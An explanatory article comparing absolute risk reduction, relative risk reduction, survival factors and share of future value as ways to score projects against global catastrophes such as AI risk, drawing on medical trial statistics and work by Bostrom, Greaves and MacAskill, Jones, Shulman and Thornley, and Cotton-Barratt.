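# Absolute risk reduction, relative risk reduction and share of future value as measures of catastrophe prevention

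## Several ways to score the same reduction in risk

Risk reduction is the amount by which an action lowers the probability of a bad event. People who try to prevent global catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war or the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), use it to decide which projects deserve money and effort. Absolute risk reduction is the number of percentage points by which a project lowers the risk. Relative risk reduction is the proportion of the original risk that the project removes. Other measures count how much of the value of humanity's long-term future the project secures in expectation. These measures can rank two projects in opposite orders even when each is calculated correctly.

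Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, meaning an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. All other causes together carry an independent 10% chance. A safety programme then cuts the AI risk from 20% to 19%. How much has it achieved?

### Points, proportions and denominators

If r₀ is the risk before the programme and r₁ is the risk after it, the absolute reduction is r₀ − r₁. Here that is one percentage point of AI risk, or 100 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). To get through the century, humanity must survive both AI and every other risk, and the programme raises the chance of that from 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% to 0.81 × 0.90 = 72.9%. Total risk therefore falls from 28% to 27.1%. The drop is 0.9 points rather than a full point because in some cases the programme prevents an AI catastrophe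 but another catastrophe happens anyway.

The relative reduction is (r₀ − r₁) / r₀. Cutting AI risk by one point out of 20 reduces it by 5%, but reduces total risk by 0.9 points out of 28, or about 3.2%. Saying that the programme "cuts existential risk by 5%" is misleading, because the 5% is relative to AI risk and readers will take it as relative to total existential risk.

Even with the denominator settled, a "reduction" can be relative or absolute. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, defines a relative reduction by f as taking a risk r to (1 − f)r, and an absolute reduction by f as taking it to r − f. The difference is small when a risk of 80% is reduced by 10%, which leaves 72% on the relative reading and 70% on the absolute one, but the same reduction to a 10% risk leaves either 9% or nothing. The two readings differ by a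 factor of 1/r. At a starting risk of 20%, removing one percentage point does five times as much as removing one percent of the risk, and at a starting risk of 1% it does a hundred times as much. The two are easy to confuse. Thorstad's own post gave "20% to 18%" as an absolute reduction of 10%, until a reader pointed out that it should have been 20% to 10%.

The word "fraction" is no less ambiguous, because several different fractions correctly describe the same programme. It removes a twentieth of AI risk and about a thirty-first of total risk, and it raises the chance of survival by an eightieth of its previous value.

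A risk figure also depends on the period it covers. Per-century risk is the chance of catastrophe in one century. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over a longer period, and for a constant per-century risk r over N centuries it equals 1 − (1 − r)^N. A constant risk of 10% per century gives a cumulative risk of about 65% over a thousand years, so reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is not the same as reducing the thousand-year risk by one point. The 20% in the running example is the risk for this century only.

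### From risk to value

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent takeover by AI systems with worthless goals would qualify even if some people survived. The 2025 essay *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* lists extinction estimates of about 4% from the forecasting platform Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), next to Ord's 16% for total existential risk this century. These estimates differ partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because Ord was estimating something broader.

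Estimates of catastrophic risk can differ solely because they use different thresholds for how bad a surviving future must be to count as a catastrophe. Ord treats the value left after an existential catastrophe as zero, and remarks that at most about a tenth of the future's value could remain. The research organisation Forethought sets a much lower threshold. Its paper *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives extinction the value 0 and the best feasible future the value 1, where "best feasible" means a future at the 99.99th centile of one's probability distribution over how valuable the future will be. An outcome is "near-0" if it lies within 0.1 percentage points of zero. If the future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, Ord's threshold is 1% and Forethought's is 0.1%, so a world worth 0.5% counts as a catastrophe for Ord but as survival for Forethought.

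The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. (A lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying £50 has an expected value of £5.) Suppose the future is worth 10% of the best feasible one if humanity survives the century, and nothing otherwise. The programme raises the probability of survival from 0.72 to 0.729. The expected value therefore rises from 0.72 × 10% = 7.2% of the best feasible future to 0.729 × 10% = 7.29%, a gain of 0.09 percentage points. In general, the gain is the fall in total risk multiplied by the value of the future if humanity survives.

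The programme's gain of 0.09 points looks tiny partly because, on these numbers, even eliminating AI risk would gain little. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) considers a case with an 80% chance of survival and a future that, if we survive, is also worth 10% of the best feasible. Eliminating all 20 points of risk in that case gains 2% of best feasible value. In our example, eliminating AI risk would leave the other 10% of the risk in place, so it would gain 1.8 points. The programme's 0.09 points are a twentieth of that, which is the same 5% relative reduction.

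Ord prefers to work with a ratio, the survival factor, which is the chance of survival after the intervention divided by the chance before it, or (1 − r₁) / (1 − r₀). In his example, survival rises from 80% to 81%, which gives 81/80 = 1.0125. The other 10% of risk doesn't change this figure, because it multiplies both chances by 0.9: 72.9/72 is also 1.0125. Ord pictures humanity's future as a curve of value over time, with the area under the curve as the total. An intervention against near-term risk adds (factor − 1) × the value of the future. In this example, a permanent 1.25% improvement in the value of every later moment would add the same amount. This is why he finds percentage changes convenient. A year of faster progress and a rise in the quality of life have no common unit, but they can be compared once each is written as a percentage.

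Ord leaves the near-term risk out of "the value of the future" in that formula, reasoning that it shrinks the value of every option he is comparing by the same proportion. A figure that has to stand alone must include that risk. The correct calculation is therefore 1.25% of 7.2%, which gives 0.09 points as before. Taking 1.25% of the surviving future's 10% would overstate the result at 0.125 points.

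In the table, v is the value of a surviving future as a share of the best feasible one, set at 10%.

| Measure | Formula | If AI were the only risk | With the other 10% of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction | r₀ − r₁ | 1 point | 0.9 points |
| Relative reduction | (r₀ − r₁) / r₀ | 5% | about 3.2% |
| Survival factor | (1 − r₁) / (1 − r₀) | 1.0125 | 1.0125 |
| Share of best feasible value | (r₀ − r₁) × v | 0.1 points | 0.09 points |
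| Proportional gain in expected value | survival factor − 1, if v stays the same | 1.25% | 1.25% |

A "one percent" improvement is also ambiguous when the measure is value, because it can mean one percentage point or 1% of the remaining shortfall. Forethought treats expected value as the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future given survival, and compares work on the two factors when they are at 80% and 10% respectively. Adding one percentage point to the value of the future given survival does 8 times as much good as adding one point to the chance of survival. The ratio rises to 36 if the work instead removes 1% of each shortfall, because the shortfall in value is 90 points and the shortfall in survival is only 20.

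### The same distinction in medicine

Doctors have dealt with this problem for decades, with much better data. In a placebo-controlled trial, researchers give one group of patients a treatment and another a placebo, then count the bad events in each. The absolute risk reduction is the event rate in the placebo group minus the rate in the treated group. The relative risk reduction is that difference divided by the placebo group's rate. *An Assessment of Clinically Useful Measures of the Consequences of Treatment* (Laupacis, Sackett and Roberts, 1988) introduced a third measure, the number needed to treat. This is the number of patients a doctor must treat, over a stated period, to expect to prevent one event, and it equals 1 divided by the absolute risk reduction.

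Cook and Sackett (1995), in *The number needed to treat*, used the example of blood pressure drugs to show that the same relative reduction in risk can mean very different absolute reductions. Among patients with moderately raised blood pressure, about 20% on placebo would have a stroke within five years, against 12% on the drugs. That is an absolute reduction of 8 percentage points, a relative reduction of 40%, and a number needed to treat of about 13. Patients with mildly raised blood pressure have a risk of only 1.5% without the drugs. The drugs also cut their risk by 40%, but that is only 0.6 percentage points, so a doctor would have to treat 167 of them for five years to prevent one stroke. A doctor who saw only the relative reductions might well treat both groups equally aggressively.

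The relative figure is still useful because it often carries over from one group of patients to another when the absolute figure does not. A doctor whose patient has a 10% risk of stroke cannot use the trial's reduction of 8 percentage points. She can take 40% of 10%, which gives a reduction of 4 points and a number needed to treat of 25. Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo (2026), in *Relative risk reduction is not enough*, recommend this procedure for individual patients, provided that the relative effect applies to them. They also show that weighing a treatment's benefits against its harms requires absolute figures. In a trial of aspirin for people with type 2 diabetes, serious vascular events fell by 1.1 percentage points and major bleeding rose by 0.9 points.

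*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guidance on reporting randomised trials, recommends reporting both the absolute and relative reductions whenever the main outcome is a yes-or-no event, since neither gives a complete picture alone. Reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found that only 8% to 20% of trials followed this recommendation.

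Readers who see only the relative reduction have to guess the absolute risks. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a live BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers were told that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, and others that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. Both groups were then asked for the actual risks. The median guesses in the 50% group were close, at 17 and 9 in 100, but the typical reader in that group was off by 11 percentage points on the higher risk. The typical reader in the other group, who only had to remember the number, made no error on it.

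The parallel with catastrophes is imperfect. Trial researchers can count strokes in two groups of people, but there is only one twenty-first century to observe. If a programme cuts risk from 20% to 19%, the number needed to treat is 100, meaning that the programme would have to run in a hundred centuries like this one to avert one catastrophe on average. The 20% and the 19% are both judgements, so there is no direct equivalent to the medical practice of multiplying a well-measured relative reduction by a well-measured baseline risk.

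### Two projects that change places

A second project might halve a smaller risk, from 1% to 0.5%. The AI programme cuts its risk by twice as many percentage points, but the second project achieves ten times the relative reduction, 50% against 5%. Like the absolute measure, the survival factor favours the AI programme, at 1.0125 against about 1.005.

Either project can rank higher when measured by share of future value. If any surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, the AI programme gains 0.1 points and the small-risk project 0.05, taking each risk alone. But if the worlds rescued by the small-risk project would be worth 30%, and those rescued from AI still only 10%, the small-risk project gains 0.15 points and ranks higher. Such a difference could exist. Forethought argues that a world which needed saving is probably badly run in other respects, and some dangers may be stronger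 signs of this than others.

The measures rank two projects the same way if both start from the same level of the same risk and save the same future. The project that removes more percentage points of risk also removes the larger proportion and has the higher survival factor. The measures can rank projects differently when the starting risks or the futures at stake differ, and choosing between the measures then depends on a few questions about the world.

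The choice of measure depends partly on whether anybody knows the starting risk. If the estimates of 1% and 20% are both right, and either catastrophe would destroy the same future, the AI programme prevents more expected loss, and it is hard to see why the 50% relative reduction should favour the other project. But if the smaller risk is really 2% and the project still halves it, the project removes a full percentage point, as much as the AI programme. If the risk is 4%, it removes two points, which is more than the AI programme does. An engineer might have good reason to think that a safeguard halves a danger but little idea how large the danger is. In that case, the relative reduction is the better-supported number.

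Removing a point of AI risk is worth less if another catastrophe is likely to destroy the future anyway, whether in the same century or a later one. The sums above also assume that any catastrophe destroys all future value. If one danger would end humanity and another would leave a damaged civilisation that might recover, reducing each risk by a point would not be equally valuable.

A project can also help without lowering the risk of catastrophe. One that left every risk unchanged but raised the value of a surviving future from 10% to 10.125% of the best feasible one would add 0.72 × 0.125, or 0.09 points of best feasible value, as much as the AI programme does. Its absolute and relative risk reductions would both be zero.

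## The case for absolute percentage points

If a catastrophe has probability r and would destroy something worth V, which could be a number of lives, a sum of money or the entire value of the future, the expected loss is r × V. A project that lowers the probability from r₀ to r₁ therefore saves D × V in expectation, where D = r₀ − r₁. For a given V, the saving depends only on D, not on the starting risk. Going from 20% to 19% saves as much as going from 2% to 1%, even though the first removes a twentieth of the risk and the second removes half.

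Suppose there are a thousand worlds like ours. At a risk of 20%, two hundred of them end in catastrophe, and a project that removes one percentage point saves ten. At a risk of 2%, only twenty end in catastrophe, but removing one point still saves ten. The people in those ten worlds gain the same thing in both cases, regardless of how many other worlds were in danger.

Percentage points therefore convert directly into the units of V. With about 8 billion people alive, one point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths, and one basis point to 800,000. Anyone who knows a project's cost can then calculate the cost per point and compare it with the cost of other ways to save lives.

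### Very small reductions in risk

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Thorstad (2023) reconstructs the calculation in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom imagines that humanity never leaves Earth and keeps a population of one billion for another billion years. That comes to 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10^-8, would then save an expected 10^8 lives, or a hundred million. Bostrom regards the estimate as conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

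Bostrom's calculation neither includes nor needs a figure for the current level of risk. Its weak point is V, the value of the future. Thorstad objects that humanity would also have to survive every later century for all 10^16 lives to be lived, so reducing this century's risk alone secures far fewer of them.

Bostrom also proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb for anyone trying to do good impartially. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He had argued in an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste", that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who want the greatest total welfare and are neutral about risk. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes both claims and then argues against Maxipok.

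Percentage points of existential risk are the natural score under Maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an OK outcome. That probability is 100% minus the total existential risk, so each point a project takes off the risk adds a point to the probability. The same relative reduction can add more or less, depending on how large the risk was to begin with. Someone who follows Maxipok and can fund only one project should prefer cutting a 20% risk to 19% over halving a 1% risk, if nothing else differs. They should also give no credit to a project that makes an OK outcome better without making it more likely.

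That last implication is easiest to accept if nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best feasible one (a claim known as Dichotomy), because there would then be little to gain by improving the OK ones. But Bostrom called Maxipok at best a rule of thumb. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that description and says a heuristic should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with the alternatives, and on that view a few counterexamples don't refute Maxipok.

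### Three projects compared

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use the same arithmetic to compare actual projects. They defend the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. Their main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10^24. They also use a "restricted" estimate of 10^14, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years and that there are no digital minds. Even on the restricted estimate, removing a millionth of a percentage point of extinction risk is worth a million lives.

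They then estimate how much spending could reduce particular risks. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would cut that chance by at least 1% in relative terms. The absolute reduction would be at least 0.001 percentage points, or a tenth of a basis point. They make similar estimates for strengthening health systems against pandemics and for finding the remaining asteroids more than 10 km across. The table gives their figures, and the results in the last column come from the restricted estimate.

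| Project | Risk over the century | Proportion removed | Chance of preventing the catastrophe | Cost | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | about 1 in 15 billion | 5% | about 1 in 300 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.00003 |
| Health systems | about 1 in 22,000 | 1% | about 1 in 2.2 million | $250 billion | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | 100 |

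Asteroid detection has the largest relative reduction, five times that of either alternative. But it is by far the least likely of the three to prevent a catastrophe, because the danger it addresses is so remote. Greaves and MacAskill compare the projects with insecticide-treated bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100 by preventing malaria. Only the AI spending does better than bednets on the restricted estimate, but all three projects do on the main estimate, which makes every figure in the last column ten billion times larger.

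Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures. They deliberately set the 0.1% below the 1–10% that experts tend to give, and the 1% is their own judgement. An error in either figure changes the result in proportion. If the spending would prevent only 0.01% of AI catastrophes, $100 would save one life rather than a hundred, which is still forty times as good as spending it on bednets.

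### Whether absolute figures exaggerate

Thorstad objects that absolute figures inflate a reduction in risk by a factor of 1/r, where r is the starting risk. The inflation is only moderate when r is high.

If a programme reduces a 20% risk by 1% of itself, the risk falls by 0.2 percentage points, so an advocate who multiplies 1% by V overstates the benefit fivefold. Greaves and MacAskill avoid this error by multiplying the 1% of AI catastrophes prevented by the 0.1% chance of a catastrophe before multiplying by the number of future lives. Without that step, their estimate would have been a thousand times too high.

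If the programme lowers the risk from 20% to 19%, then 1% of V is the correct answer. The factor of 1/r appears only when someone mistakes an absolute figure for a relative one, or vice versa. Thorstad accepts that Bostrom must mean an absolute reduction for the argument to make sense, and that the resulting claim is "not strictly speaking false". Writing "percentage points" instead of "percent" is enough to remove the ambiguity.

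Thorstad's argument is stronger if the worry is that percentage points can make a reduction sound easier than it is. A cut of one percentage point sounds modest, and it is modest if the starting risk is 20%, but if the starting risk is 1%, it means eliminating the risk. Readers therefore need to know the starting risk to judge whether a claimed reduction is believable, but not to work out what the reduction would be worth if the claim were true.

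### Counting only people alive today

Many readers will reject the examples so far because they depend on enormous numbers of future people, but V doesn't have to include the future.

Governments already put a price on absolute reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that US agencies estimate how much people will pay to lower their chance of dying this year by a small amount, often 0.01 percentage points. The agencies can ask people directly or look at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

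*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this price to AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States' annual gross domestic product (GDP) per head of about $85,000. The GDP figure covers one year, while the $10 million covers the rest of a person's life, perhaps forty years or more. Jones reckons that if the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, people might reasonably pay 5% to 10% of their income each year to avoid it. He also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

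Being willing to pay for safety is no use if money can't buy it, so Jones builds a model of what the spending achieves. A typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing AI risk for a period of ten years. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone or doesn't. If x is the amount spent and δ(x) is the risk that remains, the best level of spending satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

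The left side is the satisfaction the person would get from consuming one more dollar. On the right, −δ′(x) is the risk that one more dollar removes, V is the value of the person's future life, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. The right side is therefore D × V for a single dollar.

Jones also writes the condition in terms of relative reductions. The ratio of safety spending to consumption then equals the product of three factors: the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, the risk itself, and the value of remaining life in years of consumption. He uses rough lower bounds of 0.01% for the fall, 1% for the risk and 180 years for the value of remaining life, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. The relative reduction is useful here only after Jones multiplies it by the starting risk, which converts it to an absolute reduction.

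For the full model, he assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best annual spending is 23.2% of GDP if the initial risk is 2%, and 8.3% if it is 0.5%.

The starting level of risk affects how much people should spend, but it doesn't change the value of avoiding a given chance of death. Jones assumes that a given amount of money removes a given proportion of the removable risk, so when the risk is twice as high, each dollar removes twice as many percentage points. Each point therefore costs less in the riskier world, and people should buy more of them.

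Jones then ran the model ten million times, varying the initial risk (0% to 2%), the share of that risk that could be removed (none to all), the value of a life ($5 million to $15 million), the effectiveness of spending and the length of the period. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. In 33.1% it was zero, typically because the risk was very low or the money would have achieved little. For example, an initial risk of 0.1% would not justify any spending under the other baseline assumptions.

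None of this includes any value for future generations. When Jones includes as many future people as are alive today, the baseline figure rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend is far above what anyone spends now.

The value of a life is the best-supported number in this model, because agencies have decades of data on wages and dangerous jobs. Jones has no comparable data on how much AI risk a year's GDP would remove, so he tries a wide range of values. His result is therefore strong evidence that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a great deal to people now alive, but much weaker evidence that anyone could buy that reduction at the prices he assumes.

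### A cost-benefit test for governments

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley list measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that the US government could fund for a decade for less than $400 billion. These include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley claim that the whole package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. In other words, if we imagine many worlds like ours in 2025, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand.

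With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, a catastrophe that killed 5 billion would give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. Reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays all the costs immediately and that all the benefits come ten years later, and discount at 7% a year. This reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

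These assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that estimate, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than twenty times the costs.

Shulman and Thornley put the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade at about 1.85%, but they don't use this number to calculate the $646 billion. If the risk were 5%, removing 0.1 percentage points would be worth just as much. The 1.85% is useful for checking whether the claim is believable, because it implies that the package would have to remove about a twentieth of the risk. That seems possible for $400 billion, though they base this on judgement rather than measurement.

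Leaving out the far future also has a political advantage. If V is Bostrom's 10^16 lives, almost any sacrifice by people alive today would be worth making for a tiny cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley say that this argument "overshoots", because voters would not accept such a policy and a democratic government could not keep to it. If V covers only the government's own citizens, the same formula implies that the government should stop when another project would cost more than D × V. They expect a government that followed this rule to reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave the far future enormous weight, since the best projects would be worth funding either way and further spending would bring steeply diminishing returns.

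### What the formula assumes

Projects can be ranked by percentage points alone only if V is the same for each, which it isn't if they prevent different kinds of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley cite Toby Ord's estimates that the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a hundred years is 5%, but the chance of one that causes an existential catastrophe is only 0.1%. On those numbers, about one such war in fifty would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Cutting the risk of nuclear war by one percentage point might save tens of millions of lives in expectation, but would cut existential risk by only about 0.02 points. A well-stocked refuge, by contrast, could lower existential risk by letting a few survivors rebuild civilisation, while saving hardly anyone alive today.

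V must also be independent of the starting risk. If a dangerous century is a sign that later centuries will be dangerous too, the future a project saves is worth less in a high-risk world than in a low-risk one, so the starting risk would still matter.

The formula also allows only two outcomes, one where the catastrophe destroys V and one where V survives intact. Partial losses need a separate calculation. Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion, for example, leaves out every disaster that kills fewer than 5 billion people. They calculate the benefit of preventing pandemics on the scale of Covid-19 separately, using an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost.

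Finally, D has to be a reduction in total risk, so an AI programme that removes one percentage point of AI risk gets credit for only 0.9 points when other causes carry a 10% risk.

Other projects can change D. Shulman and Thornley give the example of an engineered pathogen that has a 10% chance of infecting more than a thousand people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the first chance, and a detection network would halve the second. Either project on its own removes 0.5 percentage points, but whichever comes second removes only 0.25 because the first has already halved the risk. A funder who adds the two scores together will therefore expect no risk to remain, although a quarter of it does. The relative reduction is 50% for each project in either order.

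## The case for proportional reduction

Safer laboratories and a detection network each halve the risk from an engineered pathogen, whichever comes first, because each acts on one step towards catastrophe. If outbreaks were ten times rarer, the network would reduce the risk by a tenth as many percentage points, but it would still prevent half of the catastrophes and be just as hard to build.

Many safeguards reduce a risk by about the same proportion whatever its size. A test that catches half of all dangerous AI systems does so whether such systems are common or rare, so cutting a risk from 20% to 10% takes about as much work as cutting one from 2% to 1%. Removing one percentage point is therefore much harder when the risk is 2% than when it is 20%.

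For some risks, percentage points are a better guide to effort than proportional reduction. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the objection that cutting a risk from 20% to 10% may be harder than cutting one from 2% to 1%, and that it would be more realistic to compare 20% to 19% with 2% to 1%. The objection is right when a risk is large because it has many separate sources. Suppose each unguarded weapons store adds about one percentage point of risk, and every store costs the same to secure. Halving a 20% risk then means securing ten stores, while halving a 2% risk means securing one.

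### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time, often compare problems by their scale, tractability and neglectedness. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford University, gave these words exact meanings in a talk called *Prospecting for Gold*. Cotton-Barratt (2016) starts with the value of a little extra work on a problem and splits it into three factors:

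value gained / extra work = (value gained / share of the problem solved) × (share solved / proportional increase in work) × (proportional increase in work / extra work)

The first factor is scale, the value of solving another one percent of the problem. The second is tractability, the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in work would solve. The third is 1 divided by the total work on the problem, so it is larger when fewer people are working on it. Cotton-Barratt calls this "uncrowdedness" because some people use "neglected" to mean that a problem deserves more resources. He admits that the equation is trivial, since the added terms cancel, but he thinks the separate factors are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. Forethought also prefers to define scale by proportions, including when it compares survival with the quality of the future.

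Solving 1% of an existential risk problem means removing 1% of the existing risk. If the risk is r and the future is worth V, this reduction is worth 0.01 × r × V, so the scale of the problem includes the starting risk. Multiplying tractability by neglectedness gives the relative reduction from one more unit of work, and multiplying that by r gives the absolute reduction. The method is consistent with valuing a project at D × V, where D is the absolute reduction in risk it achieves. Its advantage is that an evaluator can estimate the size of the danger and the effect of the work separately.

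*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses proportional reduction to score tractability, which it calls solvability. An evaluator estimates, on a scale from 0.01% to 100%, what fraction of the remaining problem people would solve if they doubled the direct effort on it. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem gets the same score as a certainty of solving a tenth of it.

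### What a doubling buys

Evaluators ask about doublings because they often expect logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. One reason to expect this is that people may have little idea how hard a problem is, so solving it might take twice the work done so far or a thousand times as much. If the total work needed is as likely to be between one and two times the work done so far as between two and four times, or four and eight, then each doubling is equally likely to solve the problem.

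Cotton-Barratt worked this out in an earlier essay on research funding. If z is the work done so far, and there is a probability p of success by the time the total reaches y, a small extra unit of work has a k/z chance of solving the problem, where

k = p / ln(y/z)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a thousand times as much work would make AI safe. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so each doubling has about a 5% chance of success. If success would eliminate the AI risk, each doubling removes about 5% of it in expectation. The safety programme that cuts AI risk from 20% to 19% would therefore amount to doubling the field.

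The table applies the same rule to a 20% risk and a 2% risk. The spending figures are invented, and both fields begin with a total of $1 billion.

| Total spent | Added since the row above | Risk that began at 20% | Risk that began at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | – | 20% | 2% |
| $2 billion | $1 billion | 19% | 1.9% |
| $4 billion | $2 billion | 18% | 1.8% |
| $8 billion | $4 billion | 17% | 1.7% |
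| $16 billion | $8 billion | 16% | 1.6% |

Halving a risk of either 20% or 2% takes ten doublings of spending, which would bring the total to about $1 trillion. Removing one percentage point costs $1 billion when the risk is 20%, but about $1 trillion when it is 2%.

Later percentage points also cost more than earlier ones. The first point off the larger risk costs $1 billion and the fourth costs $8 billion. A $1 million donation to a field that has spent $1 billion removes about 0.007% of the risk, or about a seventh of a basis point if the risk starts at 20%. The same donation to a field that has already spent $10 billion would remove a tenth as much.

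"The same share" can mean a share of the original risk, as in the table, or a share of whatever risk remains, as in the 80,000 Hours definition. The two rules give similar results at first. Four doublings reduce a 20% risk to 16% under the first rule and to 16.3% under the second. After twenty doublings, the first rule gives a risk of zero, which is hard to believe, while the second leaves about 7%.

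### How far to trust the logarithm

The evidence for logarithmic returns comes mostly from science and industry. Cotton-Barratt collected several examples in an essay proposing a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields with many different problems. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady pace even though the resources going into science grow exponentially. Annual approvals of new drugs in the United States follow much the same pattern. In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut the remaining cost by a fixed percentage.

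Cotton-Barratt expects the law to fail at both ends of a field's life, with higher returns at the start and lower ones near the end. One study he cites, by Roland Wagner-Döbler, found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a faster-rising square-root pattern in new ones. These studies count discoveries, drugs or leading contributors. Nobody can count averted extinctions this way, so applying the law to existential risk also requires assuming that steady progress in a field steadily reduces danger.

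Better knowledge of a problem can also replace the assumption of ignorance. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* calls the logarithmic model "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting guess for people who know little about a problem's structure. The commenter gives the example of the Covid-19 vaccine, where doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would have given no appreciable chance of vaccinating billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. The essay itself gives the example of clearing a pile of rubbish from a garden, where each extra dollar removes about the same amount until the pile is gone, as is the case with the weapons stores.

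Returns can also diminish more slowly than a logarithm implies. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, has said it tends to treat the returns to its grants as logarithmic by default. But according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, it used a different curve for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. Doubling a budget halves the value of the next dollar under logarithmic returns, but lowers it by only about 23% on the curve used for GiveWell.

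Where the logarithm does hold, tractability varies less than people might expect. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* starts from a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. The essay argues that most solvable problems are easier than that. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but such opportunities are rare. Most problems therefore fall within a hundredfold range. The exceptions include problems with no solution, such as building a perpetual motion machine, and problems that nobody knows how to begin solving.

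The scale of problems varies much more. The essay says many alignment researchers put the existential risk from AI at around 30%, which is 300 times the 0.1% it cites from Ord for nuclear war. If the hundredfold range is right, an evaluator who looks only at proportions ignores the factor that varies most.

### Agreeing on the share but not the level

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree about what a safety programme would do. A sceptic might put the risk at 1% and a pessimist at 20%, yet both might expect the programme to remove 5% of it. They can use such shared estimates to choose between two AI safety programmes without agreeing on the size of the risk.

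An online estimator based on Cotton-Barratt's method separates the two judgements. *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, the post that introduced it, explains that users first estimate the total existential risk from highly capable AI, given all the safety work that people will do anyway. They then estimate what percentage of the bad scenarios a doubling of the safety community would avert. One reader complained that they were now confused about two quantities instead of one. Someone replied that both were still hard to estimate, but that they found it much easier to judge a reasonable range for each than for the original quantity, the chance that one person's career would avert a catastrophe.

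People are less likely to agree on the proportion of risk that extra work would remove when they disagree about why the risk is high or low. Someone might put the risk at only 1% because they think AI companies will solve the main problems for commercial reasons, in which case extra safety work may add little. Someone who puts it at 95% may think the problem is too hard for any current approach and expect that doubling the work would also achieve very little. These two people and someone with a moderate estimate could disagree about the proportional reduction as well as the level of risk, giving three different figures for each.

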